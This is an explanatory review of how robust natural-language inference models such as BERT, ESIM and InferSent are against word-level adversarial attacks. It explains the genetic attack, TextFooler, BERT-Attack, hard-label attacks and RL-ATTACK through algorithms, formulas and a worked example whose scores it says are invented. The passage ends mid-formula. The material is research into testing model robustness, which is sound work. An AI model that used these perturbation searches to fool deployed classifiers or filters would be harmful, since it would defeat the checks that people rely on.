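# Robustness of natural-language inference models to word-level adversarial attacks

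## The inference task, the datasets, the models and the measures of robustness

Natural-language inference (NLI), also called textual entailment, is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers use it to test how well a computer model captures the meaning of sentences. Two large English datasets, SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2017), are used for both training and testing, and neural networks trained on them label roughly 70% to 90% of ordinary test pairs correctly. Accuracy falls sharply when a program searches for small wording changes that make a network err. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) changed one or two words per sentence in a sample of SNLI pairs and cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model from Google, from 89.4% to 4.0%.

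Some researchers take such a collapse as evidence that the models are fragile. Others reply that the original labels are no longer correct for many of the changed sentences, which would make the attack invalid. The models may also never have learned how the meanings of particular words relate to each other. To choose among these explanations, readers need to know what the labels mean, where the sentences came from, how a model assigns a label to a pair of sentences, and what the accuracy figures measure.

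### What the three labels mean

Every NLI example pairs a premise, which the reader takes as given, with a hypothesis, which the reader judges against it. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI and illustrated its labels with a single premise, "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Label | Hypothesis | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
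| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | The dogs may be full-grown, and the premise mentions no stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | The dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. |

Entailment runs in one direction. *Focus On Facts* (2026), a paper on numerical representations of text, gives the pair "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" and "A person is reaching up." The first entails the second, but the second does not entail the first because it leaves out the shirt. For the same reason, "puppies" cannot replace "animals" in the table above, because "There are puppies outdoors" would be neutral.

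In logic, a premise entails a conclusion when the premise cannot be true while the conclusion is false, but NLI uses a weaker standard. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini described an early version of the task, with only the labels true and false, in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). They counted an inference as true if it was very probable, even if not certain. One of their texts mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis says that he died in 1993. The pair is labelled true, although he could in theory have died of his wounds in 1994. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* repeats what became the usual definition, that a text T entails a hypothesis H if people who read T would normally conclude that H is very probably true.

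Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, compared this standard with several notions from logic and found mismatches in both directions. Some everyday entailments are not logical ones. From "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived", an ordinary reader concludes that some died, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived. "There are Algerians in Paris" logically implies "There are Algerians in France" only with the added premise that Paris is in France. Conversely, some logical implications are inferences that no ordinary reader would draw. A self-contradictory sentence logically implies every other sentence, and a few axioms imply theorems that are very hard to prove. Korman and colleagues therefore proposed that T entails H when a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring H from T.

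*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) distinguishes formal entailment, which holds whatever the non-logical words mean, from semantic entailment, which depends on their meanings. For example, "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what "thin" and "overweight" mean. NLI entailment is usually semantic, and in practice annotators' judgments determine the labels. Word-level attacks therefore often replace the words on which the inference depends. Whether the original label still holds then depends on how people read the new sentence, which no proof procedure can determine.

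Annotators agree least about the neutral label. Bowman and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, and got 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) attributes the disagreement to the category itself, which includes both sentences on unrelated topics and hypotheses that merely add detail to the premise.

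### How crowd workers wrote SNLI and MultiNLI

SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, holds 570,152 pairs. Nearly all its premises are captions from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 descriptions of some 30,000 photographs. Bowman and colleagues recruited about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and showed them captions without the photographs. For each caption, a worker wrote three alternatives: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The premises average 14.1 words and the workers' hypotheses 8.3, since the workers tended to stop as soon as the relation was clear.

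The correct label for a sentence pair can depend on whether both sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences about a boat sinking, one set in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they report one event, but the pair is neutral if they may report two. The instructions encouraged workers to assume a single event by asking for captions of the same photo, which the workers never saw. Bowman and colleagues concede that this mitigates the problem without fully solving it. The assumption decides the label in many single-word cases, because swapping one noun for an incompatible one produces a contradiction only when the two sentences describe the same scene.

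About a tenth of the pairs, including all of the development and test sets, were each labelled by four more workers. A label became the "gold" label if at least three of the five people (the author and the four workers) chose it. About 2% of these pairs had no such majority, and standard evaluations leave them out. All five agreed on 58.3% of the pairs, and an individual's label matched the gold label 89.0% of the time.

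Captions describe concrete visible scenes, so SNLI contains little about time, belief or possibility. To cover a wider range of language, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres of American English. Five genres appear in the training data: fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides. The other five appear only in the development and test sets: the 9/11 Commission's report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction from Oxford University Press, and short popular pieces on linguistics. The "matched" evaluation sets use the first five genres and the "mismatched" sets use the second five, so the gap between the two scores indicates how well a model handles unfamiliar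 kinds of text.

Williams and colleagues followed the SNLI collection procedure. The 387 workers read a line of text and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation or event in it, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. Williams and colleagues adapted the prompts to the genre, with separate versions for written non-fiction, speech, fiction, letters and the 9/11 report. Individual labels matched the gold label 88.7% of the time, almost exactly as in SNLI. This surprised them, because they had expected more trouble deciding whether two sentences concern the same event in abstract government prose than in captions. The premises average 22.3 words, longer than those in SNLI.

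In both datasets, workers usually wrote new sentences rather than editing the premise. Only 1.6% of SNLI hypotheses and 1.2% of MultiNLI hypotheses differ from their premises by the addition, substitution or shuffling of one word. Models therefore train on few pairs that differ by only one word, though such pairs would isolate what that word contributes. Most SNLI entailments nevertheless depend on ordinary vocabulary and grammar. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) separates these explicit entailments from implied ones, which need an extra step of reasoning or world knowledge, and puts the implied share in SNLI at 9.33%.

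The writers also left annotation artifacts, habits of phrasing that give away the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) classified about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI correctly from the hypothesis alone. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports 54.3% for a hypothesis-only classifier on MultiNLI.

### How each model reaches a label

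Most research on word-level attacks against NLI concerns three models: InferSent, ESIM and BERT. They differ mainly in the stage at which they combine the words of the premise with those of the hypothesis.

InferSent keeps the two sentences apart until the end. Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, wanted a general-purpose way of turning a sentence into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and used NLI as the training task. The model goes through these steps:

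1. It looks up a ready-made vector of 300 numbers for each word in the premise.
2. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time while updating a memory, goes through the sentence from left to right, and another goes from right to left. The model joins their two states at each word, so that every word now has a vector that reflects its context.
3. For each position in these vectors the model keeps only the largest value that occurs anywhere in the sentence, a step known as max pooling. One vector of 4,096 numbers, *u*, now stands for the whole premise.
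4. The same encoder turns the hypothesis into a vector *v*.
5. The model places *u*, *v*, their absolute difference |*u* − *v*| and their element-by-element product end to end. A small classifier turns this into a probability for each label.

If an attacker replaces "running" with "jogging" in the hypothesis, the change affects InferSent's prediction only through the hypothesis vector *v*. The model cannot compare the new word with individual words in the premise. This way of comparing sentence vectors is still in use. *Focus On Facts* fed almost the same features to simple classifiers on SNLI in November 2026.

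ESIM, the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model, makes that word-by-word check explicit. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2016), in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*, also begin with word vectors and a pair of LSTMs, but they keep the context-sensitive vector of every word where InferSent would pool them. Call these vectors *a*(1), *a*(2) and so on for the premise, and *b*(1), *b*(2) and so on for the hypothesis. The model then aligns the two sentences by attention. It scores each pair of words by the dot product

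*e*(*i*, *j*) = *a*(*i*) · *b*(*j*),

which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. For premise word *i* it converts the scores into weights that sum to one,

*w*(*i*, *j*) = exp *e*(*i*, *j*) / Σₖ exp *e*(*i*, *k*),

and uses them to form a weighted average of the hypothesis vectors, *ã*(*i*) = Σⱼ *w*(*i*, *j*) *b*(*j*). In effect *ã*(*i*) is the part of the hypothesis that corresponds to word *i*. In the example of the dogs, one would expect the average for "dogs" to consist mostly of "animals." The same calculation runs in the other direction for each word of the hypothesis.

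To compare the sentences locally, the model then joins *a*(*i*), *ã*(*i*), their difference and their product into one longer vector, which Chen and colleagues hoped would sharpen relations such as contradiction. A second pair of LSTMs processes these comparisons in order, the model takes the average and the maximum over each sentence, and a classifier produces the label. Accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.0% to 87.0% without the difference and the product, and to 86.3% with a plain feed-forward network in place of the first pair of LSTMs.

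The decomposable attention model is a simpler relative of ESIM. It uses attention to align the words of the two sentences, compares each word with its counterpart and adds up the comparisons, without using word order. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) reached 86.3% accuracy on SNLI with this model in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*.

BERT mixes the two sentences from the first layer on, and it starts the task with far more prior exposure to language. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained the network on 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and Wikipedia, using two exercises. In one, the network had to predict a random 15% of the words (or rather word pieces) from the context on both sides. A blank marker usually replaced the selected word, but in a tenth of these cases a random word replaced it, and the network still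 had to recover the original. In the other, the network had to predict whether one passage followed another or came from elsewhere in the corpus.

For NLI, BERT receives the premise and hypothesis as a single sequence, with a special marker at the start and another between the sentences. Each word's input vector also encodes which sentence the word belongs to. The smaller version, BERT-base, has twelve layers and 110 million parameters. In each layer, every word's vector draws on the vectors of all the other words in both sentences, so the model aligns premise and hypothesis repeatedly while it processes each sentence. A single new layer uses the final vector at the opening marker to score the three labels. Training on labelled NLI pairs adjusts this layer and the rest of the network together.

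Jin and colleagues trained all three models before attacking them, and their scores on the standard test sets are the natural baseline:

| Model | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | MultiNLI, mismatched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InferSent | 84.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% |
| ESIM | 88.0% | 76.9% | 76.5% |
| BERT-base | 90.7% | 83.9% | 84.1% |

The ranking is clear, but the second decimal place of these scores means little, and even the whole percentage points can vary. Williams and colleagues got only 72.3% and 72.1% on MultiNLI from their own implementation of ESIM, more than four points below the figures in the table. BERT's 90.7% on SNLI is slightly above the 89.0% rate at which individual annotators matched the gold label. That human figure is, if anything, too high, because each annotator's own vote helped determine the gold label.

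All three models date from 2016 to 2018. Large language models have since left little room for improvement on ordinary test pairs. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) treats everyday NLI as saturated, in contrast to inference over mathematical text. It also endorses a finding by Madaan and colleagues that the pairs on which large models still miss the gold label are mostly pairs on which people also disagree. Both datasets nevertheless remain in use, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluates large language models on them.

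### What an attack does and how to score it

A word-level attack starts with a pair that the target model, the classifier under attack, labels correctly. It then searches for a way to change the predicted label by replacing, adding or deleting words, usually in the hypothesis, and stops when it succeeds or runs out of options. Constraints may require a replacement to be the same part of speech as the original, for instance, or the new sentence to keep a minimum similarity to the old one. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the premise is about a child with wet hair and a beach ball, and the attack changed "The child is at the beach" to "The youngster is at the shore."

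Their attack is black-box, meaning that it uses the target model's outputs but not its weights, gradients or training data. The outputs include the model's confidence in each label, so the attacker can tell whether a change has moved the model closer to an error even when the label stays the same. Against BERT, the attack needed about 60 queries per SNLI example.

Three numbers describe the outcome:

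- *After-attack accuracy* is the share of all tested examples that the model still labels correctly once the attack has finished. Examples that the model got wrong at the outset count as wrong here too.
- *Attack success rate* is the share of the originally correct examples for which the attack found a change that fooled the model.
- *Perturbation rate* is the share of words in the attacked sentence that the attack changed.

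Some papers report accuracy after the attack, and others report the attack's success rate. If *A* is the accuracy before the attack and *A*′ the accuracy after it, the success rate is (*A* − *A*′) / *A*. Jin and colleagues tested 1,000 SNLI pairs. BERT labelled 894 of them (89.4%) correctly before the attack and 40 (4.0%) after it, so the attack fooled the model on 854 of the 894, a success rate of 95.5%. Jin and colleagues published both measures for InferSent, which allows a check on the formula. InferSent's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 3.5%, which gives a success rate of 95.8%, matching the figure they report.

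After-attack accuracy and attack success rate can rank models differently. If an attack succeeds on 90% of the pairs a model originally classified correctly, a model that started at 90% accuracy falls to 9%, and one that started at 70% falls to 7%. The first model looks more robust by after-attack accuracy, though the attack was equally effective against both.

Perturbation rates are hard to interpret without the sentence length, because replacing one or two words in a short sentence gives a high rate. "The youngster is at the shore" has two new words out of six, a rate of 33%. The average rate against BERT on SNLI was 18.5%, or about one and a half words in an eight-word hypothesis.

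None of these numbers involves a human reader. An attack succeeds when the model's prediction changes. Counting that change as an error assumes label preservation, meaning that the correct label of the pair stays the same after the attack. When this assumption fails, the model may have been right to change its prediction.

### Worst case and average case

After-attack accuracy is an estimate of worst-case accuracy, which counts a sentence pair as correct only if the model gives the right label to *every* permitted variant of it. One error among dozens of variants makes the whole pair count as wrong. An after-attack accuracy of 4.0% therefore cannot be compared directly with the 33% or so that blind guessing would score on a fixed list of sentences with three equally common labels.

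A model can label most altered sentences correctly and still have very low accuracy after an attack. Suppose it labels each variant of a sentence correctly with probability 95%, independently of the others, and the attack can try 60 variants. Its average accuracy on altered sentences is 95%, but its worst-case accuracy, the probability that it labels all 60 correctly, is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. This calculation is rough. Errors on real variants are not independent, because the variants share most of their words, and attacks use many of their queries to choose which words to change.

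The alternative is to alter the sentences once, without consulting the model, and measure ordinary accuracy on the result. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018) provides a fixed test of this kind. Every model is tested on the same sentences, and people can check the labels in advance. The score is an average over the changes chosen for the test, so it gives little indication of what a determined search would find.

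In Jin and colleagues' experiments, BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell to 4.0% when the attack first ranked words by their influence on the prediction. It fell only to 59.2% when the attack picked words at random, with the share of changed words held at 18.5%. The random version still tried out replacements on the model, so substitution with no feedback would presumably have reduced accuracy even less.

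They also tested the other models on the changed sentences that had fooled one model. On the sentences that had fooled InferSent, ESIM scored 62.7% and BERT 67.7%, while InferSent's score is zero by construction. These sentences are a fixed altered set for ESIM and BERT, since the search had targeted InferSent.

After-attack accuracy is also only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. When an attack fails on a pair, a more thorough search under the same constraints might still succeed. Looser constraints can also lower the figure, because they admit more variants. When Jin and colleagues dropped the requirement that the new sentence be similar to the old one, the same BERT model's accuracy on matched MultiNLI pairs fell from 9.6% to 7.9%. After-attack accuracies are therefore comparable only when the attack and its constraints are the same.

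## The case that entailment models are fragile

The researchers who designed the best-known word-level attacks take low after-attack accuracy as evidence that NLI models are fragile. They reason roughly that a competent reader gives the same label before and after a rewording that barely changes a sentence's meaning, so a model that switches labels must have relied on the particular words, even if its original answer was correct. They conclude that if a program can make the model switch labels this way on nearly every test sentence, ordinary test accuracy overstates how well the model understands language.

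Adversarial attacks began in image recognition, where changing many pixels by amounts too small for people to see can make a classifier fail. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues pointed out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) that text has no equivalent to these invisible changes. Readers notice every changed word, and a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. An attack on text therefore succeeds if people still classify the altered version correctly but the model does not.

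An attack on text needs a search to find changes that make the model err, and filters to reject changes that would spoil the meaning or the grammar. The argument for fragility depends on the filters as much as on the search, because it assumes that the changes leave the correct label the same. Between 2018 and 2026 the searches became far more efficient, but the filters did not become stricter, and one of the newest attacks limits little besides the number of changed words.

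### The genetic attack

The black-box attack by Alzantot and colleagues reads the target model's confidence in each label. It is a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them and breeds new candidates from the best ones. Its basic operation, called Perturb, changes one word:

1. Pick a word of the hypothesis at random, skipping common articles and prepositions. Words with many close neighbours in a set of counter-fitted embeddings have a higher chance of selection. These are word vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart.
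2. Collect the eight nearest neighbours of the word, and discard any that lie beyond a fixed distance.
3. Use a language model to rate how well each neighbour fits the surrounding words, and keep the best four.
4. Try these four in the target model, and keep the one that most raises its confidence in the wrong label that the attacker wants.

The attack first applies Perturb 60 times to the original hypothesis, which gives a population of 60 variants. A variant's fitness is the target model's confidence in the wrong label the attack aims to produce. If the model assigns that label to the fittest variant, the attack has succeeded. If not, the fittest variant passes unchanged into the next generation, and the algorithm fills the other 59 places with "children". For each child, it draws two parents at random, favouring fitter ones, and takes each word from one parent or the other with equal probability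 (crossover). Perturb then changes one more word in the child (mutation). The search stops after 20 generations if no variant has succeeded.

Crossover lets the attack combine changes that are too weak on their own. Suppose one variant of "A runner wants to head for the finish line" has "racer" in place of "runner", and another has "wishes" in place of "wants". Their child has a one in four chance of inheriting both changes.

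The best evidence that entailment models are fragile comes from cases like one published by Alzantot and colleagues, in which replacing a single word changed the model's prediction. The premise was "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line", and the model labelled a hypothesis about the runner as entailment with 86% confidence. When "racer" replaced "runner" in the hypothesis, the model predicted contradiction with 43% confidence, the highest of the three labels. A person striving for a finish line would ordinarily be called a racer, so it is hard to see how the new hypothesis could contradict the premise.

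The full test used 500 SNLI pairs that the model had labelled correctly. The attack could edit only the hypothesis and could change at most 25% of its words. It had to turn entailment into contradiction or contradiction into entailment, so a switch to neutral did not count. It succeeded on 70% of the pairs and changed 23% of the words on average, or about two words in a nine-word hypothesis. The same method had succeeded on 97% of movie reviews in a sentiment task, and the researchers attributed the lower rate on SNLI to its shorter sentences. A simpler attack that applies Perturb greedily, without a population, never succeeded on SNLI under these limits.

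The target, with a test accuracy of 83%, was a weak model even for 2018. It adds up the word vectors of each sentence, which discards word order, and passes the two sums through three further layers. BERT did not hold up much better, even though every replaced word in the simpler model shifts the sentence's representation directly. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, reran the genetic attack against BERT and reduced its accuracy on SNLI to 14.7%, using 613 queries per example.

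### TextFooler

TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, goes through the sentence once and doesn't use a population of candidate sentences. It starts with the words that most affect the target model's prediction, and it counts any wrong label as a success. Jin and colleagues required that people give the altered sentence the same label as the original, that its meaning stay similar, and that it sound natural.

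To find the influential words, TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how the model's confidence changes. Write *F*(*Y*, *X*) for the confidence in the correct label *Y* given the sentence *X*, and *X*∖*w* for the sentence without the word *w*. If the predicted label stays the same after the deletion, the importance of the word is the loss of confidence:

*I*(*w*) = *F*(*Y*, *X*) − *F*(*Y*, *X*∖*w*).

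If the deletion changes the prediction to another label *Z*, the formula adds the confidence that *Z* has gained:

*I*(*w*) = [*F*(*Y*, *X*) − *F*(*Y*, *X*∖*w*)] + [*F*(*Z*, *X*∖*w*) − *F*(*Z*, *X*)].

The extra term moves words whose absence flips the prediction towards the top of the ranking.

The example of the child with the beach ball shows how the attack proceeds. The premise is "A child with wet hair is holding a butterfly decorated beach ball", and the hypothesis is "The child is at the beach." The correct label is neutral, since a child can hold a beach ball anywhere. The sentences and the two final replacements come from Jin and colleagues. **All scores below are invented, and so are the other candidate words.**

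| Deleted word | Confidence in neutral | Confidence in entailment | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (none) | 0.80 | 0.15 | |
| The | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| child | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| is | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| at | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| the | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| beach | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Removing "beach" changes the predicted label from neutral to entailment, so the longer formula applies: (0.80 − 0.35) + (0.60 − 0.15) = 0.90. TextFooler then filters out stop words (very common words such as "the", "is" and "at") because replacing them often makes the sentence ungrammatical. This leaves "beach" ranked first and "child" second.

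For "beach", TextFooler looks up the 50 nearest words in the counter-fitted embeddings and keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Suppose five words qualify: "shore", "seaside", "coast", "coastal" and "sand". The part-of-speech filter removes "coastal", which is an adjective. The attack then uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate network that turns sentences into vectors, to compare the sentence before and after each replacement, and drops any candidate whose similarity score is too low. Suppose this removes "sand". TextFooler submits the remaining three versions to the target model.

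| New hypothesis | Neutral | Entailment | Predicted label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The child is at the shore. | 0.52 | 0.42 | Neutral |
| The child is at the seaside. | 0.63 | 0.31 | Neutral |
| The child is at the coast. | 0.58 | 0.36 | Neutral |

None of them changes the model's prediction. TextFooler therefore keeps "shore", the word that most reduced confidence in the correct label, and moves on to "child". The same lookup and filters leave three candidates.

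| New hypothesis | Neutral | Entailment | Predicted label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The kid is at the shore. | 0.49 | 0.45 | Neutral |
| The youngster is at the shore. | 0.41 | 0.53 | Entailment |
| The infant is at the shore. | 0.38 | 0.55 | Entailment |

Two versions succeed, so the attack stops minimising confidence and picks the one more similar to the original, which here is the sentence with "youngster". The search has taken 13 queries: one for the original sentence, six for the deletions and six for the replacements. Real searches against BERT on SNLI averaged 60 queries because the candidate lists are usually longer.

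The procedure is greedy, meaning that it settles one word before moving to the next and never goes back. It would not find, for instance, that "kid" and "seaside" also work together. But for a sentence with four replaceable words and 50 candidates for each, it needs to try at most 200 of the almost 6.8 million possible variants.

The attack by Jin and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 89.4% to 4.0% by changing 18.5% of the words. BERT was the strongest of the standard NLI models at the time, and Jin and colleagues called the size of the drop unprecedented. They took it as a sign that the model's predictions depend on a few keywords.

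It is less clear how well the filters preserved meaning. On SNLI the sentence-level check made almost no difference. Without it, BERT's accuracy fell to 3.6% instead of 4.0%, and the average similarity score went from 0.45 to 0.44. Jin and colleagues explain that the encoder is not very sensitive to changes of meaning in short sentences. They also describe the check inconsistently. In the prose, it compares each new sentence with the original, but in the pseudocode it compares each one with the latest altered version, in which case small shifts could add up. For NLI, then, whether the hypothesis keeps its meaning depends mostly on whether neighbouring words in the embeddings are synonyms.

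### Why 95.8% against 70.0% is not a fair comparison

Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler's 95.8% success rate on SNLI with the genetic attack's 70.0% and said TextFooler beat the previous state of the art against the same target model, but the two experiments differed in nearly every respect.

| | Genetic attack | TextFooler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target model | Sums of word vectors, 83% test accuracy | InferSent, 84.6% test accuracy |
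| Goal | Swap entailment and contradiction | Any wrong label |
| Limit on changed words | 25% | No fixed share |
| Candidates for each word | At most 8, cut to 4 by a language model | At most 50, before the filters |
| Success rate | 70.0% | 95.8% |

These differences all make TextFooler's task easier, except for the target model, whose effect is hard to guess. "The youngster is at the shore" would have failed under the genetic attack's rules because it changes a third of the words. The genetic attack's test would also have excluded the pair because its correct label is neutral.

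Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) later repeated the mistake in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, listing the same 70.0% as a result against InferSent, which the genetic attack's designers had not tested.

The rerun by Li and colleagues offers a better comparison because both attacks target BERT. If BERT's accuracy started at 89.4% for both, the genetic attack, which lowered it to 14.7%, had a success rate of 83.6%, against 95.5% for TextFooler. The gap shrinks from 26 percentage points to 12. TextFooler's clearest advantage is that it needs about a tenth as many queries.

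### BERT-Attack

A word's neighbours in an embedding space are the same in every context, so a replacement chosen from them may not fit the sentence. Jin and colleagues found that their attack, TextFooler, had replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other", though "testify" is related to "show" only in another sense. Li and colleagues' attack, BERT-Attack, uses BERT to suggest replacements. It uses two copies of the network. One is the target, trained on labelled NLI pairs, and the other suggests replacements by predicting words from their context, as in BERT's original training.

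BERT-Attack ranks words much as TextFooler does, but it masks each word instead of deleting it. A word's importance is the resulting drop in the target model's score for the correct label. The attack then passes the complete sentence through the second copy of BERT and takes the most probable words at each position as candidate replacements.

The attack deliberately leaves the original word visible at this stage. If it masked "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT would have no basis for ranking a word for a cat above "dog", which fits equally well. With "cat" visible, BERT's suggestions tend to stay closer to it. A single pass also produces candidates for every position, whereas the genetic attack reruns a language model for each replacement it considers.

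BERT splits rare words into pieces, so replacing them takes an extra step. A word of three pieces, with ten alternatives for each piece, has 1,000 combinations. BERT-Attack converts the combinations back into words, ranks them by perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model), and keeps the most plausible ones. In a test on MultiNLI premises, skipping multi-piece words raised BERT's after-attack accuracy from 11.9% to 14.7%, so the step helps the attack a little.

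BERT-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI to 7.4% by altering the hypotheses. TextFooler had reduced it further, to 4.0%, but BERT-Attack changed fewer words (12.4%) and needed only 16 queries per example. Ranking the words of an eight-word hypothesis takes about eight queries, which would leave only about eight for trying replacements. Supporters of the fragility view find the result more worrying for this reason, because an error found in so few attempts suggests that many rewordings would have worked, whereas one that takes hundreds of queries to find might be a rare accident.

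One MultiNLI example supports the view that entailment models are fragile. The premise "Some rooms have balconies" contradicts the hypothesis "All of the rooms have balconies off of them" if readers take "some" to mean "not all". When BERT-Attack changed "some" to "many", BERT switched its prediction from contradiction to neutral. Readers who infer "not all" from "some" would normally infer it from "many" as well, so the original label still seems right.

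However, an obvious weakness of the method is that antonyms and unrelated words can fit the same context as synonyms. Li and colleagues acknowledge that BERT suggests some of both. They removed antonyms with a synonym dictionary when they attacked sentiment classifiers, but they describe no such step for NLI, where replacing a word with its opposite can easily turn entailment into contradiction. They did apply a threshold on sentence similarity.

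### Attacks that use only the predicted label

The attacks described so far all use the target model's confidence scores. Many online services return only a label, and Maheshwary and colleagues argued that a realistic attack should work with the label alone. Such attacks are called hard-label attacks.

Without confidence scores, the importance ranking breaks down. In the worked example, deleting "child" lowered the confidence in neutral from 0.80 to 0.66, but the label stayed the same. A hard-label attacker who made that query would have learned almost nothing about the word. Maheshwary and colleagues therefore reversed the direction of the search. Their attack begins with a badly distorted sentence that already fools the model, and then works back towards the original:

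1. Replace words with random neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings, restricted to the same part of speech, until the predicted label changes.
2. Put the original words back one at a time, beginning with those that restore the most similarity, for as long as the model continues to err.
3. Run a genetic algorithm on what remains. Fitness is now similarity to the original sentence, and every candidate has to keep the model fooled.

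If the random start produces "The infant is at the coast" and BERT labels it as entailment, the attack puts "child" back and queries BERT again. If the label is still entailment, "infant" was unnecessary, and only "coast" needs a closer substitute. On SNLI, the random start alone changed 34.6% of the words, and the later steps cut this to 16.7%.

The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI to 5.2%, close to the result of TextFooler, which used the model's confidence scores. The published examples vary in quality. In one, the attack changed the hypothesis "The nation's income is divided into portions" to "divided into fractions", and BERT switched from entailment to neutral, although the two sentences mean nearly the same thing. In another, the premise places larger ski resorts 90 minutes away. The attack changed "ski resorts" in the hypothesis to "skating resorts", and BERT again switched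 to neutral, which was correct because the premise doesn't mention skating.

Later hard-label attacks kept the random start but improved the search back toward the original sentence. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *TextHacker*, noticed that replacing a word in the original rarely changes the label, while replacing one in a sentence that already fools the model often restores the original label. The altered sentence therefore reveals much more about which words matter. TextHacker records these label flips in a table of weights for words and positions, and uses the table to decide which changes to undo.

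Two other attacks, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, treat word replacements as movements in the continuous space of word vectors, so they can estimate a direction of improvement. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared both with the attack of Maheshwary and colleagues and with its own method, which rechecks the similarity after restoring each word. With a budget of 1,000 queries, all four attacks reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI to the same 1.3%, because they used the same random start, which alone determines whether an attack succeeds. They differed in how close they then came to the original sentence. HQA-Attack reached an average similarity of 0.54 and LeapAttack 0.35.

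The 1.3% is therefore a finding about random replacement. If a program keeps drawing random neighbours for the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs of a hypothesis, it will almost always find a version that BERT labels differently. This is strong evidence for the fragility view if the neighbours are true synonyms. If many of them are not, a sentence with several random replacements may well have a different correct label, and keeping it close to the original afterwards does not guarantee that the original label is correct again. Maheshwary and colleagues had reported 5.2% for the same attack, probably in part because they excluded examples with more than 25% of the words changed.

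Results are very different when attacks are allowed far fewer queries. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ran eight hard-label attacks on BERT, including TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and TextHacker, with a limit of 100 queries per example. Success rates were 22–26% on SNLI and 38–55% on MultiNLI. A 26% success rate would reduce a model's accuracy from 89% to about 66%.

Their own attack, PivotAttack, performed best on both datasets, though only by 0.3 percentage points on SNLI. Starting from the original sentence, it looks for "pivot" words that keep the prediction from changing. To test whether "beach" is a pivot, it would keep that word, blank out others at random, and count how often the label stays neutral. If one word does not keep the label stable, it adds a second. A statistical procedure for choosing among uncertain options directs the queries towards the most promising sets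 of words. PivotAttack then replaces the pivots with their neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings.

The number of queries is probably not the only reason for the lower success rates. These attacks changed about 8% of the words, half the share in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which suggests a tighter limit on edits as well. Even so, an attacker who sees only labels and has 100 attempts fails on about three out of four SNLI pairs, which weakens the claim that every sentence is a small edit away from an error.

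### RL-ATTACK, an attacker trained on its target

TextFooler and BERT-Attack follow the same procedure against every model and don't use the results from one sentence to improve the attack on the next. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained an attacker on the specific model it would target, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each result. The attack is still black-box, but it requires the target's confidence scores.

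The attacker is a BERT network that suggests replacement tokens, the words and word pieces in BERT's vocabulary. Most of the network stays fixed, and training adjusts only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters. In each round, the attacker picks random positions in a training pair, draws a replacement for each from its current probabilities, and submits the altered pair to the target. The reward combines two quantities:

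*r* = *α* · *r*(adv) + (1 − *α*) · *r*(sem).

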